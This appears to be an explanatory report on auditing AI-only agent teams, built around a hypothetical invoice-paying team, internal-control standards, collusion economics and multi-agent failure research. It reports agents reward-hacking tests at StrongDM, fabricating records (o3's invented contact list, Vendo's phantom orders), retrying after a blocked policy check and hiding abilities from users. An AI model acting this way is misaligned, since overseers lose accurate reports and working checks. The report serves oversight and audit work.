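# Auditing an organizational unit staffed entirely by AI agents

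## What is a team staffed entirely by AI agents, and what must an audit of it establish?

An agent team is an organisational unit in which AI agents do all the work, including reviewing and approving. Someone gives the team an instruction, and the agents then assign tasks to one another, check the results and decide whether to act on them. Auditing such a team means working out afterwards, from evidence, what it did and whether it was entitled to do it. An outside auditor is a person or body that does this from outside the organisation running the team and reports on the team's conduct to others, such as shareholders, customers or a regulator.

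Companies began to run units of roughly this kind in 2025. The largest outside investigation of interacting agents so far, into an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, dates from 2026. Auditors of ordinary companies rely heavily on employees checking each other's work. It is unclear how much auditors can still rely on such checks when software does both the work and the checking.

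### Agents and delegation

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, break the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions (a database query, an email, a bank instruction) and turns the outcomes back into text. A program that sends a single prompt to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, so it is not an agent. An organisation can run many copies of the same model with the same instructions. Each copy has its own context (the text it has received and produced so far) and counts as a separate agent, but all the copies share any flaws in the model.

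In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, receives the instruction and splits the task into parts. It writes an instruction for each part and passes these to worker agents. A worker sends back a document, a figure, or only a message that the job is finished. The orchestrator sends the results to a reviewer agent, which checks or approves other agents' work. If the reviewer objects, the work goes back to the worker; if not, the orchestrator releases the next step. The delegation chain is the sequence of assignments from the original instruction down to the agent that acted. It can be several links long, because a worker may start further agents of its own. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent receiving a request tends to assume that somebody further up has approved it.

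### How close existing teams come

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. Software development was the exception, since commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. The best-documented cases of near-full automation come from software teams and a few experimental shops run by agents.

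In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started building an internal product from an empty code repository, on the rule that no person would write any of the code. Five months later the repository held about a million lines from some 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes). Three engineers, and later seven, directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Codex reviews its own change, requests further reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats the cycle until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Often it then merges the change itself. People may review a change but don't have to. They set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes, and the agent escalates to them when a decision needs judgement. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and Lopopolo warns that the results depend on tooling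 specific to that repository.

StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, went a step further and forbade people to review code as well as write it (McCarthy 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The agents soon began reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Given a narrow test, for example, an agent would write code that only returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test stored alongside the code. StrongDM responded by keeping many of its test scenarios outside the codebase and estimating what fraction of the software's runs through them would satisfy a user. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, described a team in which no human even looks at the code in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. People there still design the specifications, curate the scenarios and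 watch the scores, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*

The shops are closer to an ordinary business, since they spend money and get complaints from customers. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop under a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Seymour Cash granted Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic remarks that the two shared many blind spots, as one would expect of agents running on the same underlying model. Neither saw a problem with a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee pointed out the ban. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so every purchase went through a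 person, and people also stocked the shelves.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, has since opened stores and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. It also reports co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim that the businesses run without any human decision-maker. The first dismissal at the company's San Francisco shop does not fit that claim well. Luna, the agent in charge, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after staff at the lab told it to look up its own rules and assess the worker. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs itself employs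 the shop's workers.

None of these units is an agent team in the full sense, though the two software teams come closest. People write the goal and judge the product, but they have mostly withdrawn from the steps in between, where an auditor would ordinarily look for the employee who checked the work.

### A team that pays invoices

A hypothetical company staffs its accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers, entirely with five AI agents: an orchestrator, an invoice matcher, a reviewer, an approver and a payer. Together they make 10,000 payments a month, or about one every four minutes, day and night. The finance director has given them a written policy and a standing instruction to pay valid invoices when due. Under the policy, every invoice must match a purchase order and a delivery record, and a reviewer must check the match before a different agent approves the payment. Money may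 go only to the bank account listed for that supplier in the company's register.

Suppose a packaging supplier emails an $8,400 invoice for 1,200 cartons at $7 each. The orchestrator opens a case and assigns it to the invoice matcher. The matcher retrieves the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, finds that the order lists 1,200 cartons at $7 and that the warehouse received 1,200, and reports a match. The orchestrator forwards the report and the documents to the reviewer, which repeats the comparison and finds no errors. The approver then confirms that the purchasing budget covers the amount and authorises the payment. The payer instructs the bank and enters the payment in the ledger. The delegation chain for the transfer runs from the finance director's standing instruction through the orchestrator to the payer.

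Each agent leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The bank and the supplier also hold records, which the team cannot rewrite.

This company has delegated more to AI agents than an audit firm would advise. In *When AI agents interact with each other*, written for PwC Netherlands, de Boer (2026) lists financial postings among the high-impact decisions that a person should approve in advance.

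### Audit, monitoring and testing

People use the word "audit" loosely for several kinds of checking. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reconstructing behaviour from the available evidence, checking that behaviour against policy and assigning responsibility. An audit in this sense covers what the agents have already done. Live monitoring happens while they work and may include blocking an action. For example, a monitor could hold the carton payment because the amount looked unusual. Testing before release happens before the agents do any real work. A tester might give the invoice matcher five hundred invented invoices and count its mistakes.

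Testers, monitors and auditors can observe different things. Before release, a tester can inspect code and settings but not what the team will do with real invoices. A monitor can observe live actions, though only those that pass through the system it covers. An auditor can gather evidence from many systems, including the bank's, but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured, so an audit of March's payments depends on what the company chose to record in March.

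An audit complements monitoring but cannot replace it. An auditor who arrives in April can report a fraudulent transfer made in March but cannot stop it, and De Boer argues that a quarterly review comes too late for a treasury agent that adjusts its strategy to live market data. One objection to auditing is that blocking harmful actions matters more than explaining them later. Nian and colleagues accept the value of blocking but reply, convincingly, that somebody must still be able to explain why the system blocked one payment, allowed another and let a person override a third.

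### What the auditor has to establish

For the accounts-payable team, an auditor would need answers to five questions:

1. Did the recorded actions happen?
2. Is anything missing from the record?
3. Did each action have authority behind it?
4. Did each action follow policy?
5. Who answers for it?

Nian and colleagues give a similar list. They argue that an auditor must answer five questions to reach a defensible verdict: what the system did, under what circumstances, whether it broke any policy, who is responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. The list above splits their question about evidence in two, because false entries and missing entries require opposite searches. It also separates authority from policy, because a payment can satisfy every written rule even if nobody with authority to spend the money requested it.

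**Occurrence.** Agents sometimes record things that did not happen. Lichtenberg reports that when about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, Andon Labs' purchasing agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as procured when they had not been. More records from the same team may not reveal the error. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days. An auditor reading only the team's own records would have found two items that agreed with each other about a list that did not exist. For the carton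 payment, the auditor therefore needs the bank's statement and the supplier's confirmation.

To check **completeness**, the auditor starts with an outside record, such as the bank's list of outgoing transfers, and looks for the trace behind each entry. The log should include failed attempts as well as completed actions. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email and that the agent changed the content and tried again. Without that entry, an auditor cannot tell ordinary work from an evasion of the rules. An auditor also cannot tell a skipped review from an unrecorded one unless the system marks the start and end of every stage.

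**Authority.** Reid and colleagues define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, the person or body on whose behalf it works. The payer's technical ability to instruct the bank does not give it that mandate. An auditor has to trace the delegation chain from the transfer back to the finance director's instruction and confirm that each agent that assigned work had the authority to assign it. Otherwise, an agent without permission to pay could get a payment made by asking the agent that has it.

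**Policy.** Checking a rule against a record can give three results, which Nian and colleagues call comply, violate and undecidable. The result is undecidable when the rule depends on information that none of the relevant steps recorded, however many other events the log contains. The paper writes this as π(L) = ⊥, where π is the policy, L is the record and ⊥ means "undecidable". For example, the accounts-payable policy requires different agents to review and approve. If the log identifies agents only by their underlying model, and both run on the same one, an auditor could examine all 10,000 payments and still not know whether the team ever broke the rule. The formalism covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, so it can't determine whether a price was reasonable.

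**Responsibility.** Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which person or body authorised it. Logs often show only the last agent in the chain. Even a full log may not contain a decisive step, because harm can arise from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues conclude that one can then attribute the harm only to the participating agents together. A person or an organisation must still be accountable for it, because dismissal and liability mean nothing to an agent, and the company can decide in advance which one. De Boer's test is whether it would be immediately clear who in the organisation is accountable if an agent made a materially wrong decision tomorrow.

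This list is not an established procedure. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not completed a full audit of this kind on a single deployed system, and that their supporting evidence comes from tools they built themselves.

### Why testing each agent does not answer these questions

If a company gave an auditor excellent test results for each of its five agents, the auditor would learn how the agents tend to behave, but not whether the payer sent $8,400 to the packaging supplier in March, whether the log is complete, or who had authorised the purchase. At most, the results bear on the question of policy, and they can't settle even that, because agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a team.

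*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe in isolation. An agent is safe in isolation if a system consisting of that agent alone is safe on every input. The proof constructs pairs of agents in which one never makes a request and the other halts on every input when it runs alone. Both are therefore safe in isolation, but the pair is unsafe when they run together. No amount of testing the agents separately would reveal the fault, because it exists only in the combination.

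The constructed pairs are artificial, but the accounts-payable team can fail in the same way for ordinary reasons. Suppose a fraudster puts a new bank account number on the carton invoice. The matcher compares quantities and prices, which are correct. The reviewer repeats that comparison, the approver checks the budget, and the payer sends the money to the account on the invoice. Each agent follows its instructions exactly and would pass a test written from them. The policy allows payment only to the registered account, but nobody told any agent to check this. De Boer describes a subtler version in procurement, where one agent analyses demand, another researches suppliers and a third negotiates. All three may work correctly while compliance clauses lose priority between them, and the resulting contract carries risks the company never meant to accept, even though no agent broke any access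 rules.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Reid and colleagues, therefore recommends testing the system as a whole rather than its components. Testers assemble all the agents in the configuration the company will use and let them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment, because such failures often need time to emerge and spread. This is harder and more expensive than testing agents one by one. It would probably catch the missing account check if the test invoices included one with a changed account number.

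However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns that observers can blame a fault on interaction between agents when a single agent might have made the same error alone. It recommends taking the complete execution as the unit of analysis and tracing where a problem entered, which handovers it crossed and what it caused. For the accounts-payable team, that unit is one payment, from the supplier's email to the bank's confirmation, including every assignment and approval in between.

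## What do auditors rely on when employees check each other?

Employees in a human accounts department usually check each other's work, and an auditor can rely on those checks. Tracing every payment from the supplier's email to the bank's confirmation would take far too long at 10,000 payments a month. If the auditor can show that the employees' checks operate properly, most of the payments are probably right, and a modest number of direct checks is enough.

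An internal control is a procedure inside an organisation meant to prevent or detect error and fraud. The best-known account of how these procedures fit together comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body sponsored by five professional associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its 2013 framework groups 17 principles into five components. In an accounts-payable department, the control environment includes the finance director's policy and who is accountable for it. Risk assessment means working out how a false invoice could get through. Control activities are checks such as matching an invoice to an order. Information and communication include getting the order to the person who does the matching, and monitoring means finding out later whether that person still does it.

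COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework to language models and agents. It has less authority than the framework. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) explains that COSO issues its frameworks through a formal process to establish what control requires, while guidance like this helps companies apply them.

### Segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction among several parties so that none can both commit and conceal a wrong. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office lists typical arrangements in *Segregation of duties*. For example, employees who maintain supplier records cannot process invoices, and those who order goods cannot confirm delivery.

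A clerk who handled every step of a purchase alone could add a fictitious carton supplier to the register, submit an invoice for $8,400, confirm a delivery that never came and approve the payment. Every document would agree with the others. If the company divides these steps among three people, the clerk has to recruit two colleagues or deceive them. The division also helps against outsiders, since a fraudster who impersonates a supplier must fool more than one person.

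Requiring a second employee to approve each invoice protects the company in two ways. The payment system blocks the clerk who entered the invoice from approving it, and somebody with no stake in the invoice judges it and may notice that nobody ordered the goods. The company can easily have the restriction without the second judgement, for instance if the approver signs everything.

For AI, COSO recommends separating the power to configure a system from the power to approve its output. Whoever sets the confidence level above which an agent posts entries automatically should not also review those entries, and several people should approve any change to that level. Agents that assign work may also undo the segregation the company designed by the way they route tasks. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system sent the papers from a test of controls to a junior employee because the data on staff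 expertise contained a wrong tag.

COSO's guidance assumes that people remain close to the work. Under the guidance, companies should treat a model's output as a claim that needs validation, scale human checking to the risk, and name an owner for each tool. COSO accepts some automated checks, including comparing outputs from independent models, but this comparison is of little use if the models tend to miss the same faults.

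### Testing the safeguards or the payments

An auditor can gather evidence about the payments in two ways. A test of controls checks whether the organisation's own safeguards work, so that the auditor can rely on them. Substantive testing checks the transactions themselves against independent evidence.

An auditor could test the segregation of duties by following the Serious Fraud Office's suggestions, such as searching user permissions for anyone who can do two jobs that the policy separates, inspecting a sample of completed requests, and confirming that nobody can bypass the rule even under pressure. These checks don't show that the company received 1,200 cartons. For that, the auditor needs substantive tests, such as asking the supplier to confirm the invoice, comparing the ledger with the bank's statement, and counting the cartons in the warehouse.

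Auditors describe the trade-off between the two with a formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk of approving accounts that contain a material error, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's substantive tests also miss it.

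Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 50%. If the controls are worthless, control risk is 100%, and the substantive tests can be allowed to miss a material error at most 10% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.5). If tests of controls justify a control risk of 20%, the substantive tests can be allowed to miss one up to 50% of the time (0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2)), so the auditor can do far fewer of them. But if the auditor assumes 20% and the controls are in fact worthless, the real audit risk is 25% (0.5 × 1 × 0.5), five times what the auditor intended. Auditors seldom put exact numbers on these risks.

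The international auditing standard ISA 330 requires auditors to test controls when they plan to rely on them or when substantive tests alone cannot supply enough evidence. Substantive tests can fall short when software handles transactions from start to finish and the only records are electronic, which may well be the case with an agent team. Regardless of the controls, auditors must still do some substantive testing of every material class of transactions.

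ISA 330 also lets an auditor rely on earlier tests of a control that has not changed, as long as the control does not address a significant risk and the auditor retests it at least every third audit. This would rarely help with an agent team. COSO warns that models, prompts and data sources change often, sometimes without visible notice. In its example, a legal team used AI to extract clauses from contracts. A supplier's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse, and the team had to go back to the old version.

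COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI system and merely using it. If software matches ledger entries to documents and a manager approves the posting from the software's output alone, the company relies on the AI and needs to keep evidence of the prompt, the configuration and the model version. If the software only suggests matches and a responsible employee redoes all or a sample of them, the company does not rely on the AI and can keep less evidence. An accounts-payable team with no people in it always relies on the AI.

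Many companies also employ internal auditors to examine their controls. ISA 610 lets an outside auditor use their work only if their position in the company supports their objectivity, they are competent, and they work systematically, with quality control. The equivalent standard for companies listed in the United States is AS 2605, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and it also requires competence and objectivity. Under both standards, the outside auditor must do more of the work personally as the risk and the need for judgement rise, must re-check some of the internal auditors' work, and keeps sole responsibility for the opinion.

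The reviewer agent in the accounts-payable team would not qualify as an internal auditor, because it is part of the process being audited. The company could add a separate auditing agent, but the outside auditor would then have to find out who can change that agent's instructions. If the finance director can, the agent is much less independent than an employee who reports to the board.

### Collusion and override

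COSO's 2013 framework states that internal control can provide only reasonable assurance, and that even a well-designed control can fail if employees with separate duties collude or a manager overrides the procedure by ordering someone to skip it.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases collected from investigators around the world and investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Two or more people took part in 49% of cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get around controls. That is plausible, although larger schemes may also need more people.

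Investigators named override as the main weakness in 19% of cases, compared with 33% in which the organisation had no controls. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds. Their median loss was $475,000, more than nine times the median for ordinary employees. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, treats override as a risk in every organisation. It requires auditors to test journal entries, look for bias in management's estimates and examine unusual transactions, however good the controls appear.

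These figures cover only frauds that somebody found and an investigator chose to submit. If collusion helps people avoid detection, as intended, collusive fraud's share of all fraud is probably higher than 49%.

### When can a supervisor be bought?

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole modeled how an owner can keep a supervisor honest. In his model, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something a worker wants to hide. The supervisor cannot forge proof but can suppress it, and the worker may pay the supervisor to do so. To prevent this, the owner must make sure the supervisor gains more from reporting the proof than from taking the bribe.

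Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the worker, who will therefore offer up to 100 for silence. A secret payment usually loses value on the way, since cash is risky to hand over and favours are worth less than cash. If the loss is 20%, at most 80 reaches the supervisor, and the reward for reporting must exceed 80. In general

R > (1 − t)B

where R is the reward, B is what concealment is worth to the worker and t is the share lost in transfer. The fixed loss comes from a version of the model that Tirole published in 1992. In the 1986 version, the supervisor's dislike of risk plays the corresponding role, and *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) shows how one leads to the other.

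Harsher punishment for the worker makes the problem worse because it raises the bribe a guilty worker will offer, as Kofman and Lawarree (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. If concealment saves the worker from a loss of 200 instead of 100, the reward has to exceed 160. Their model therefore includes internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, and external auditors, who are honest but expensive. The owner sends an external auditor only some of the time, at random.

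A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose an external auditor re-examines one in ten of the cases that the supervisor passed, and always finds the truth. Concealment now fails a tenth of the time, so it is worth 90 to the worker, and at most 72 reaches the supervisor. If the supervisor also pays a fine of 200 when exposed, the expected fine is 20, and a reward above 52 is enough to keep the supervisor honest. With a fine above 720, the owner would need no reward. In ACFE's figures, organisations with surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, against $149,000 for those without. This is consistent with unpredictable checks being useful but doesn't prove it, because companies that hold surprise audits probably have better controls in other respects too.

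Deterring every bribe can cost more than it saves. A later model in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) assumes that some auditors are honest anyway, but the owner cannot tell which. To deter bribery, the owner must therefore reward all of them for refusing bribes. If nine supervisors in ten would never take a bribe, the owner in the example above pays more than 800 in rewards across ten reports to deter a single dishonest supervisor. Letting that supervisor collude can cost less. Adding a check also gives employees another person to collude with. According to *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, an internal control can reduce the combined payoff of owner and employees when collusion is easy, even though it raises output.

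A supervisor can also take money for not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from the usual deal, in which the supervisor looks and then misreports. In their model, the owner can ignore the first kind of collusion when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. The two look different to an auditor, because a supervisor who never looked will have left no record of opening the file.

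### Which of these safeguards work on agents?

Access restrictions work on AI agents as well as on employees. Software can refuse a payment instruction from the invoice matcher as reliably as one from a clerk, provided that the company gives every agent its own identity. De Boer recommends separate identities over shared accounts, along with tight limits on what each agent may do. An auditor can test these limits directly by logging in as the matcher and attempting a payment. An independent second judgement is much harder to establish, because a reviewer agent may share the matcher's errors.

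**Personal liability** mostly disappears. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. A company can switch an agent off, but it cannot fine or jail one. In the calculation above, removing the fine on the supervisor raises the necessary reward from 52 to 72. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to agents, because in Kofman and Lawarree's model auditors are useful only if the manager they examine has a lot to lose. The people who own and configure the agents can still be liable, which gives them a reason to supervise, but they are not present when the reviewer approves an invoice.

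AI agents may also not need a bribe to cooperate in this way. Tirole's worker has to compensate the supervisor because their interests differ. If a company tells both the matcher and the reviewer to get invoices paid on time, the reviewer may approve a doubtful one without any payment. In Anthropic's shop experiment, Seymour Cash approved Claudius's leniency towards customers without being bribed. Making side payments more expensive does not prevent this kind of agreement.

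**Rotation and compulsory leave** work on people because many frauds need constant attention to stay hidden. A clerk who covers last month's theft with this month's receipts cannot take two weeks off, because a replacement would see that the accounts do not balance. Among ACFE's cases, organisations with rotation or compulsory leave had a median loss of $65,000 and found the fraud in 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for the others. Only 27% of the victim organisations had such a policy, perhaps because training a replacement is expensive.

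Replacing an agent costs almost nothing, so the company could start a fresh reviewer for every invoice. This would end any understanding between two particular agents, unless they left each other notes in shared files. It would not remove a fault in the underlying model. A more useful form of rotation would be to have a different model occasionally redo old cases without seeing the earlier conclusions. If the company also withheld the results from the team, an auditor could use them as a test of controls.

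**Tips from colleagues** would be the largest loss if agents replaced employees. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review, the next most common methods. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, which implies that their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Researchers have begun to test whether agents report one another, but a company cannot assume that a reviewer agent will mention something odd about the approver, as a person might in casual conversation.

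Some of the other clues depend on perpetrators having private lives, which AI agents don't have. At least one behavioural warning sign appeared in 84% of cases, most often living beyond one's means (39%) or financial difficulties (29%).

Customers and suppliers can still complain. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%, and a packaging company that has not received its $8,400 has good reason to complain. But the complaint has to reach a person. Whistleblowers who bypassed formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, which in the accounts-payable team would be the orchestrator. An outside auditor should therefore ask where suppliers' complaints go, and may want to contact some suppliers directly.

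**Management override** becomes easier with agents. In a human department, a finance director who wants to push through an improper payment must persuade or frighten a clerk, who may refuse or tell somebody. With agents, the director may only need to edit an instruction. Automation also removes the ordinary employees, whose frauds were the smallest in ACFE's data, and leaves the executives, whose frauds were the largest. However, an edited instruction can leave better evidence than a conversation. De Boer wants companies to keep every version of a prompt and to approve changes formally. A change can matter even if nobody means any harm. In one of de Boer's examples, somebody replaces a reporting agent's instruction to include all potentially material disclosures with a shorter one to be concise, and the agent starts leaving out borderline items.

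### Do agents respond to reward and penalty?

The remaining safeguard is pay, since an owner who cannot threaten a reviewer might still reward it for reporting, as in Tirole's model. Some economists and computer scientists think this approach applies to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a supervisor agent delegating to specialised agents closely resembles an employer who cannot observe how much effort staff make.

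Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out how to design such a team. Each of n identical agents chooses an effort level e at a cost of ½ce², where c measures how costly effort is. The designer cannot see individual effort, only y, a noisy measure of the team's total output. The noise has variance G(n)σ², and G grows faster than n, so larger teams are disproportionately hard to measure. Each agent receives a fixed amount plus a bonus of b for every unit of y.

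A larger bonus produces more effort, since each agent chooses e = b/c. It also exposes agents to more luck, for which the designer must compensate them if they dislike risk. Balancing the two gives

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

where q is the value of a unit of output and r measures the dislike of risk. For a team of fixed size, then, noisier measurement calls for weaker bonuses. Ray's main result is that this can change when the designer also chooses the size of the team. If G is a power function, the best bonus does not depend on r, c or σ² at all, and the designer responds to noise entirely by changing the number of agents.

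For example, suppose G(n) = n² and q, r and c all equal 1. If the noise variance σ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents and the best bonus is 0.5. If σ² rises to 0.04 and the team stays at ten, the bonus must fall to 0.2. The designer does better by cutting the team to five, which returns the best bonus to 0.5.

Ray then adds a supervisor, which may itself be an AI agent. By spending resources m on monitoring, it divides the variance by m. The supervisor's bonus, β, also depends on the team's measured output, so it monitors in order to make its own pay steadier. It chooses

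m = βσ√(G(n)r / 2k)

where k is the cost of monitoring. This depends entirely on a dislike of risk, because if r is zero, m is zero and the supervisor does not monitor at all. Ray suggests that a machine might dislike variable pay because a run of low payments could exhaust its budget and shut it down. That could be true of an agent that pays for its own computing, but the reviewer in the accounts-payable team has no such budget. The supervisor in this extension also only improves a measurement. It has no evidence to suppress, so the model cannot tell an auditor how to prevent collusion between a reviewer and a worker.

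Ray's premise that agents respond to rewards is partly empirical, and Malenfant (2026) tested something close to it in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. An agent could either answer an easy question for a guaranteed 0.35 points, or forgo those points and pay a fee to uncover a hazard in another agent's case. If it paid, the team succeeded and earned 1 point, and the agent received a share of that point, which Malenfant varied. Paying therefore benefited the agent only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, the agent needed more than 45% of the team's point, although the team as a whole gained whenever the agent paid.

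OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as an economist would predict. It never paid when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when its share was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as consistent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the threshold, but still paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying left it worse off. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of those decisions, even though it showed perfect understanding of the payoffs when tested. In some of its written explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent.

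Fable 5 seemed generous in that experiment, where the other agent followed a script, but not in every setting. When both agents were free to choose and had to pass on a warning themselves, Fable 5 paid in 55.6% of cases with no fee and in only 5.6% with a fee of 0.15. An auditor could not have predicted these results from the scripted experiment.

The premise therefore holds for some models in some settings. Even in those settings, the rewards were points described in a prompt, and an agent that maximises points when told to may not pursue a bonus that nobody mentions. Agents can also work against their users when no reward is at stake. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that an AI system takes on sometimes contradictory goals from several sources, and that agents have sometimes hidden their abilities to avoid doing what a user wanted.

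If a company promised its reviewer agent points for every faulty invoice it reported, the auditor should treat the promise as another control and test it by planting faulty invoices and counting how many the reviewer reports. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the company changes the model or the wording of the promise. The test should also include sound invoices, because a reviewer that earns points only for finding faults might report faults that don't exist.

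## What goes wrong when agents delegate to and check one another?

Obvious faults for an auditor to plant in invoices include a wrong price or a changed bank account, but agent teams also fail in ways that human clerks rarely do. They may spend days looking for a file that never existed, or copy another agent's cheat after a reviewer has rejected it. Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from reading traces.

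### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of how teams of agents fail. It draws on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for assembling agents into teams. In one framework, ChatDev, agents with titles such as CEO and programmer write software together. The frameworks failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, which covered programming, mathematics and general assistance.

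To build the catalogue, six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong without fixing any categories in advance. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

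κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters because most traces lack most of the failures, so two careless annotators who ticked almost nothing would still agree most of the time.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement (kappa = 0.77). It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked. The shares below therefore include some labelling error.

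| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats a step | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.4% |
| | Guesses instead of asking | 6.8% |
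| | Restarts the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Does not check, or checks only partly | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of failures rather than of traces. Weak verification accounts for 23.5% of failures, or 17.3% not counting teams that stopped too early. Better checking could probably help more than these figures suggest, because any failure in the other two groups that spoiled the final result also got past whatever checks the team had.

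Many of the checks were superficial even though the instructions asked for thorough ones. For example, a reviewer agent would confirm that the code compiled or look for leftover "to do" comments. One ChatDev chess program passed its reviews although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that compared the result with the original goal, ChatDev's task success improved by 15.6%. The accounts-payable team's equivalent would be to check whether the company owes the supplier the money, as well as whether the invoice matches the order.

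This study used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all far behind current models, so an auditor should not expect the same percentages today. But several studies from 2026 suggest that the same kinds of failure persist.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect checking distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure. It appeared in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, compared with 83% and 43% for Kimi and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS. Repeated steps were common in both failed and successful runs (71% and 59% for Gemini), so they are weak evidence that a run failed.

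A fixed list also misses failures specific to one job. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) used language models to draw up a separate list from each system's traces. Across six domains, two lists shared, on average, only 14% of their combined entries. The tailored lists did not always help much. A coding agent solved 70% of its problems when it consulted a tailored list while working, compared with 68% when it used the original list of fourteen failures. The general list is a reasonable start for an accounts-payable team, but it does not include paying the same invoice twice.

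### Do later agents catch early mistakes?

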